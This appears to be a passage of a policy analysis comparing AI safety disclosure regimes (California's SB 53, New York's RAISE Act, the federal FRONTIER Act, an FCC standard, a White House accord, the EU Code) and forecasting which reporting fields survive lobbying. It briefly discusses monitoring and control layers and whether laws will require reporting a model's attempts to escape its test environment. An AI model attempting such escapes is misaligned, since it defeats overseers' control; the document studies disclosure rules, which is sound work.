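|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety framework; a report on each new model; serious incidents; risks from internal use | The public for the first two, the state's emergency office for the others | The legislature, and developers themselves |
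| RAISE Act, New York | Safety framework; model reports; serious incidents | The public, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The legislature and the new office |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Safety framework; model reports; audits; incidents; catastrophic risks | The public, the Commerce Department and attorneys general | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Disclosure standard under Executive Order 14365 | Undecided | Undecided | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |
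| White House accord | How well internal safety controls work | A committee of the company's own board | The companies that signed |

### California and New York

Both state laws became milder on their way through the legislature or the governor's office.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener added reporting duties to SB 53, which until then had mainly protected whistleblowers. That version would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed the audit requirement before Newsom signed the law in September.

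The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted amendments that brought it close to California's law by removing the ban and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers still have to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

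Developers cannot refuse to comply with either law, but in each state the governor could block the bill, which gave developers a single person to persuade. Hochul also had a good reason of her own for the changes, since developers would otherwise have had to follow two different sets of rules. Removing the ban affected what developers may do more than what they must report, so only the loss of the Californian audit clearly reduced the information available to users.

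The two laws differ in who can add fields later. California's statute requires only four things in an incident report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. State officials can recommend new definitions, but changing the categories of reportable incident takes a new law. New York's office can write rules, and developers must pay a levy that covers its costs.

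A reasonable forecast is a 75% chance that, at the end of 2027, California still does not require developers to report a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment. A new law covering such attempts would prove this wrong. There is perhaps a 55% chance that by then New York's office will have required at least one safety item that the statute does not list. This forecast fails if the office has issued no rules or if its rules only repeat the statute.

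### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined duties on transparency, incidents and independent verification with a preemption clause, which would have restricted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall.

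The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk:

- All of them publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
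- Large developers also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time.

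The spending test would catch a company that invests heavily but sells little, which California's revenue test could miss.

Much of the detail would come from the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. That deadline favours anyone with a text ready. The bill would also require developers to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, so papers by the Frontier Model Forum or companies' existing frameworks could easily become the first draft. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If there is none, lobbying over the thresholds could only reduce the number of companies covered. There may be legitimate reasons to raise them, as computing gets cheaper and lets weaker models cross them.

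The weakest part of the bill is the standard verifiers would apply. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects $10 billion of benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.1%. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model passes. At a 2% chance, the expected harm is $20 billion and the model fails. Neither the probability nor the benefits are easy to check, so the standard is much like the goodwill test, except that the verifier can see the company's records.

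On the other four questions, the bill looks better. Developers could not refuse to comply, and a government official, the Under Secretary, would write the rules. The Under Secretary would have to take public comments, so researchers could compare the proposed and final rules and calculate how often comments succeed. Users have also organised. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the advocate Nat Purser credits "substantial engagement and feedback" for the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Politicians have not threatened the Under Secretary, but the post does not exist yet.

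#### Letting stricter state laws survive

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", Trahan's summary lists the existing laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The preemption clause had no end date, and ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) objected that it would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to set up.

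On 19 November, Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that give people more protection than the federal act does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable.

Developers gain more from weakening the federal form if it replaces state forms than if it only sets a floor. Suppose the federal form has 20 fields and California's has the same 20 plus ten more. Under the July bill, the federal form replaces California's, so a developer that persuades the Under Secretary to drop five fields has only 15 left to complete. With a federal floor, the developer still has to complete all 30 fields on California's form, so dropping the five saves it almost no work. But a floor gives the industry less reason to support the bill.

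H.R. 9925 has three sponsors from each party and was still in committee as of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. There is perhaps a 20% chance that a version becomes law by the end of 2027. If one does, there is about a 75% chance that the first final rule on frameworks will list topics to cover without requiring any test result that all large developers must measure the same way.

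### The FCC has not started its proceeding

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC was to begin within 90 days of the Commerce Department publishing a list of burdensome state laws.

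The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding as of early December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission has been more active under the same order. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes a proposed policy statement from July, under which developers could face legal risks if they change a model's output to comply with state law and don't clearly disclose the change. The proposed statement addresses consumer protection and doesn't create a reporting template.

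An FCC standard would be unusually easy to study because the commission normally publishes the comments it receives and records of private meetings. However, the order gives the FCC a political aim before anyone has proposed a reporting field, and a weak federal form could displace stronger state ones. The commission's authority is also doubtful, since Congress gave it power over communications rather than AI models. The chance that it will adopt a standard by the end of 2027 is probably no more than 5%.

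### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the clearest case of companies writing their own template. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

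The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The standards are more important than they look because the text leaves open the possibility of later laws, and if Congress acts, it may begin with what the companies have already agreed among themselves.

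*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its board committee meet. No deadline requires the auditors to finish their work.

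*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) correctly points out that the accord does not specify who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from a requirement for qualified assessors.

Outsiders have had little access to the government's related work either. In September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government should also develop the framework openly. Without the text, groups cannot tell whether the framework omits a field they might need.

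Nearly every answer to the five questions favours the developers. The partial exception is that the White House has put political pressure on the companies to adopt some controls, instead of pressing a drafter to weaken them, but it has also told them to police themselves. All six companies will probably announce by 31 January that they have minimum standards, but there is about a 90% chance that they will not have published by then a common list of fields that lets outsiders compare their results. A published list that all six have promised to complete would prove this forecast wrong, even if the fields were poor.

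### An adopted template that the EU cut back

Developers can also lobby against a template after it takes effect, since regulators can still change it. The EU moved to cut back its sustainability reporting standards, which cover subjects such as greenhouse gas emissions, pollution and working conditions. EFRAG, a private body that advises the European Commission on corporate reporting, drafted the standards, and the Commission adopted them in July 2023. In February 2025, before most of the first reports were out, the Commission proposed to exempt about 80% of the companies covered and asked EFRAG to shorten the standards.

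| Items to report | Adopted in 2023 | EFRAG's draft, July 2025 | EFRAG's advice, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, if relevant to the company | About 800 | About 350 | A little over 300 |
| Voluntary | About 270 | None | None |

EFRAG cut the mandatory items by 61% and the whole set by about 70%. These counts overstate the loss of information, since few companies would have reported all the voluntary items and some of the mandatory ones overlapped. Companies still report their emissions. But the revised standards let a company leave out some figures if it judges that collecting them would take undue cost or effort, so an item that remains on the list may still go unreported.

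This case shows the risk of relying too much on the five questions. Four of the answers favoured a strong template. Companies had to use the standards, auditors checked the reports, and a standards body with members from outside industry had written the first draft. The users were also organised, and more than 160 investors publicly asked the Commission to keep the main rules intact. Political pressure to reduce costs for European business still outweighed these four answers.

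The Commission moved quickly, as the FASB and IASB had done during the financial crisis. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how it had prepared the proposal, partly because it had not properly justified skipping the usual consultation and impact assessment steps. The US government also objected to the rules, and the EU promised in a joint statement in August 2025 to ensure that they would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. The statement came six months after the Commission's proposal, so it cannot explain the original decision.

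The cost argument should be weaker for AI templates. The sustainability standards would eventually have applied to tens of thousands of companies, many of which had never collected the required figures. The Model Documentation Form has 37 items, and most of the developers that complete it already keep the records they need for it. Even so, politicians campaigning against red tape may not distinguish between the two.

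### The review of the EU Code

When the Commission reviews the Code, developers can again refuse to sign, and the Signatory Taskforce may give most of them an early say in the new text. Safety researchers are still less organised than rights holders. The American government could also object, as it did in 2025.

If the items in the Model Documentation Form lose content at the same rate as in the last round, about six of the 37 will become narrower or less precise. Political pressure could raise this number, but the signatories have already built systems to record the information, so they would gain less from removing a field now than in 2025. The number seems about 65% likely to fall between three and ten.

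Events may push the other way in the safety chapter. Scandals helped accounting boards repair the rules on stock options and leases, and the break-ins of 2026 could likewise lead the drafters to cover models that companies are still testing. There is perhaps a 60% chance that the next version will require developers to report a model's attempts to escape a test environment, or risks from models with no release date. General encouragement to share such information would not count.

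The Code could become weaker on routine documentation and stronger on incidents at the same time, so these two forecasts would be much easier to judge than a single forecast about whether it becomes "stricter".

### Votes that the industry lost

Technology companies have repeatedly failed to block state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. That December, the companies and the White House's AI adviser tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) quotes the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, as saying the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked for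 a veto.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the June draft of the federal bill also had opponents including industry, civil society and labour groups. After this criticism, the sponsors narrowed the preemption and then proposed to turn it into a floor.

Ramanna's theory of thin political markets predicts that companies win on technical detail, so a defender could reply that industry should be expected to lose public fights over a simple question, as these were. The reply is fair, but it could be used to explain away almost any result, which is why the forecasts above concern particular fields. Purser's account is a better counterexample than the votes, because if the FRONTIER Act gained stronger audits through outside feedback, users changed an important technical provision.

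The industry is now turning to such provisions. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Defining the measure first is sensible, but ISO published the AI management standard that defined risk as risk to the organisation, so anyone who follows his advice should check the definitions and who wrote them.

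At the same panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said he would reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. States can therefore keep producing new templates even if Congress does nothing, which gives users more chances to get a field adopted somewhere.

### Why a developer may want a demanding form

Some developers have supported disclosure laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for New York's law after it was amended, while calling for federal rules.

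A company that already discloses a lot gives up less than its rivals when a regulator requires disclosure. If its safety results are good, it also benefits when customers can compare them with everyone else's. Such a company would favor precise fields, while one with poor results would prefer vague ones.

Compliance costs can also favour the largest companies. If the tests and staff needed for a form cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the form, while one with $600 million spends 3.3%. This gives large developers a motive to support costly forms, but SB 53 weakens that motive by sparing companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. A large developer could therefore use the law against medium-sized rivals but not against start-ups.

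A company may also accept a demanding federal form in exchange for preemption, since one long form can be cheaper than several different state forms. The floor in the FRONTIER Act provides a way to test for this motive. A developer that supported the July bill to get preemption should lose interest in the new version, while one that wanted better information about its rivals should keep supporting it.

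An analyst can judge any endorsement the same way. If a developer supports a law but asks the drafters to delete the fields that outsiders can check, it probably wants the appearance of disclosure. If it asks for more precise fields, it is helping users, whatever its motive. The developer may also be sincerely concerned about the risks, but analysts often can't distinguish that from self-interest when both lead to the same request.

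### Changes of procedure that would alter the forecasts

The table shows one change for each template and a rough estimate of its effect.

| Template | Forecast | Change of procedure | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 75%: no duty to report failed escape attempts | Let the emergency office add reportable events after public comment | 50% |
| RAISE Act | 55%: the office adds a safety item | Have outside evaluators propose fields before the office meets developers | 70% |
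| FRONTIER Act, if it passes | 75%: no common test result in the first rule | Have government scientists publish a draft set of measurements first | 50% |
| FCC standard | 5%: adopted by the end of 2027 | Congress gives the FCC clear authority and a deadline | 30% |
| White House accord | 90%: no common public list of fields | Require the companies to publish a draft and answer comments | 40% |
| EU Code | 60%: new reporting on escapes or unreleased models | Have the Commission prepare binding rules in case developers refuse to sign | 75% |

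The change to the accord would have the largest effect because it would give outsiders a text to criticise for the first time. It would not ensure that the fields are good, and the companies could still ignore the comments.

Binding rules would help the Code only if the Commission prepared them before negotiations began. If it starts drafting them after a large developer has refused to sign, the developer can expect months of delay and may get its concession in the meantime. The Commission could also publish the developers' comments on each draft. That would probably change the forecast less than the threat of binding rules would, but it would make it much easier to find out why the forecast was right or wrong.
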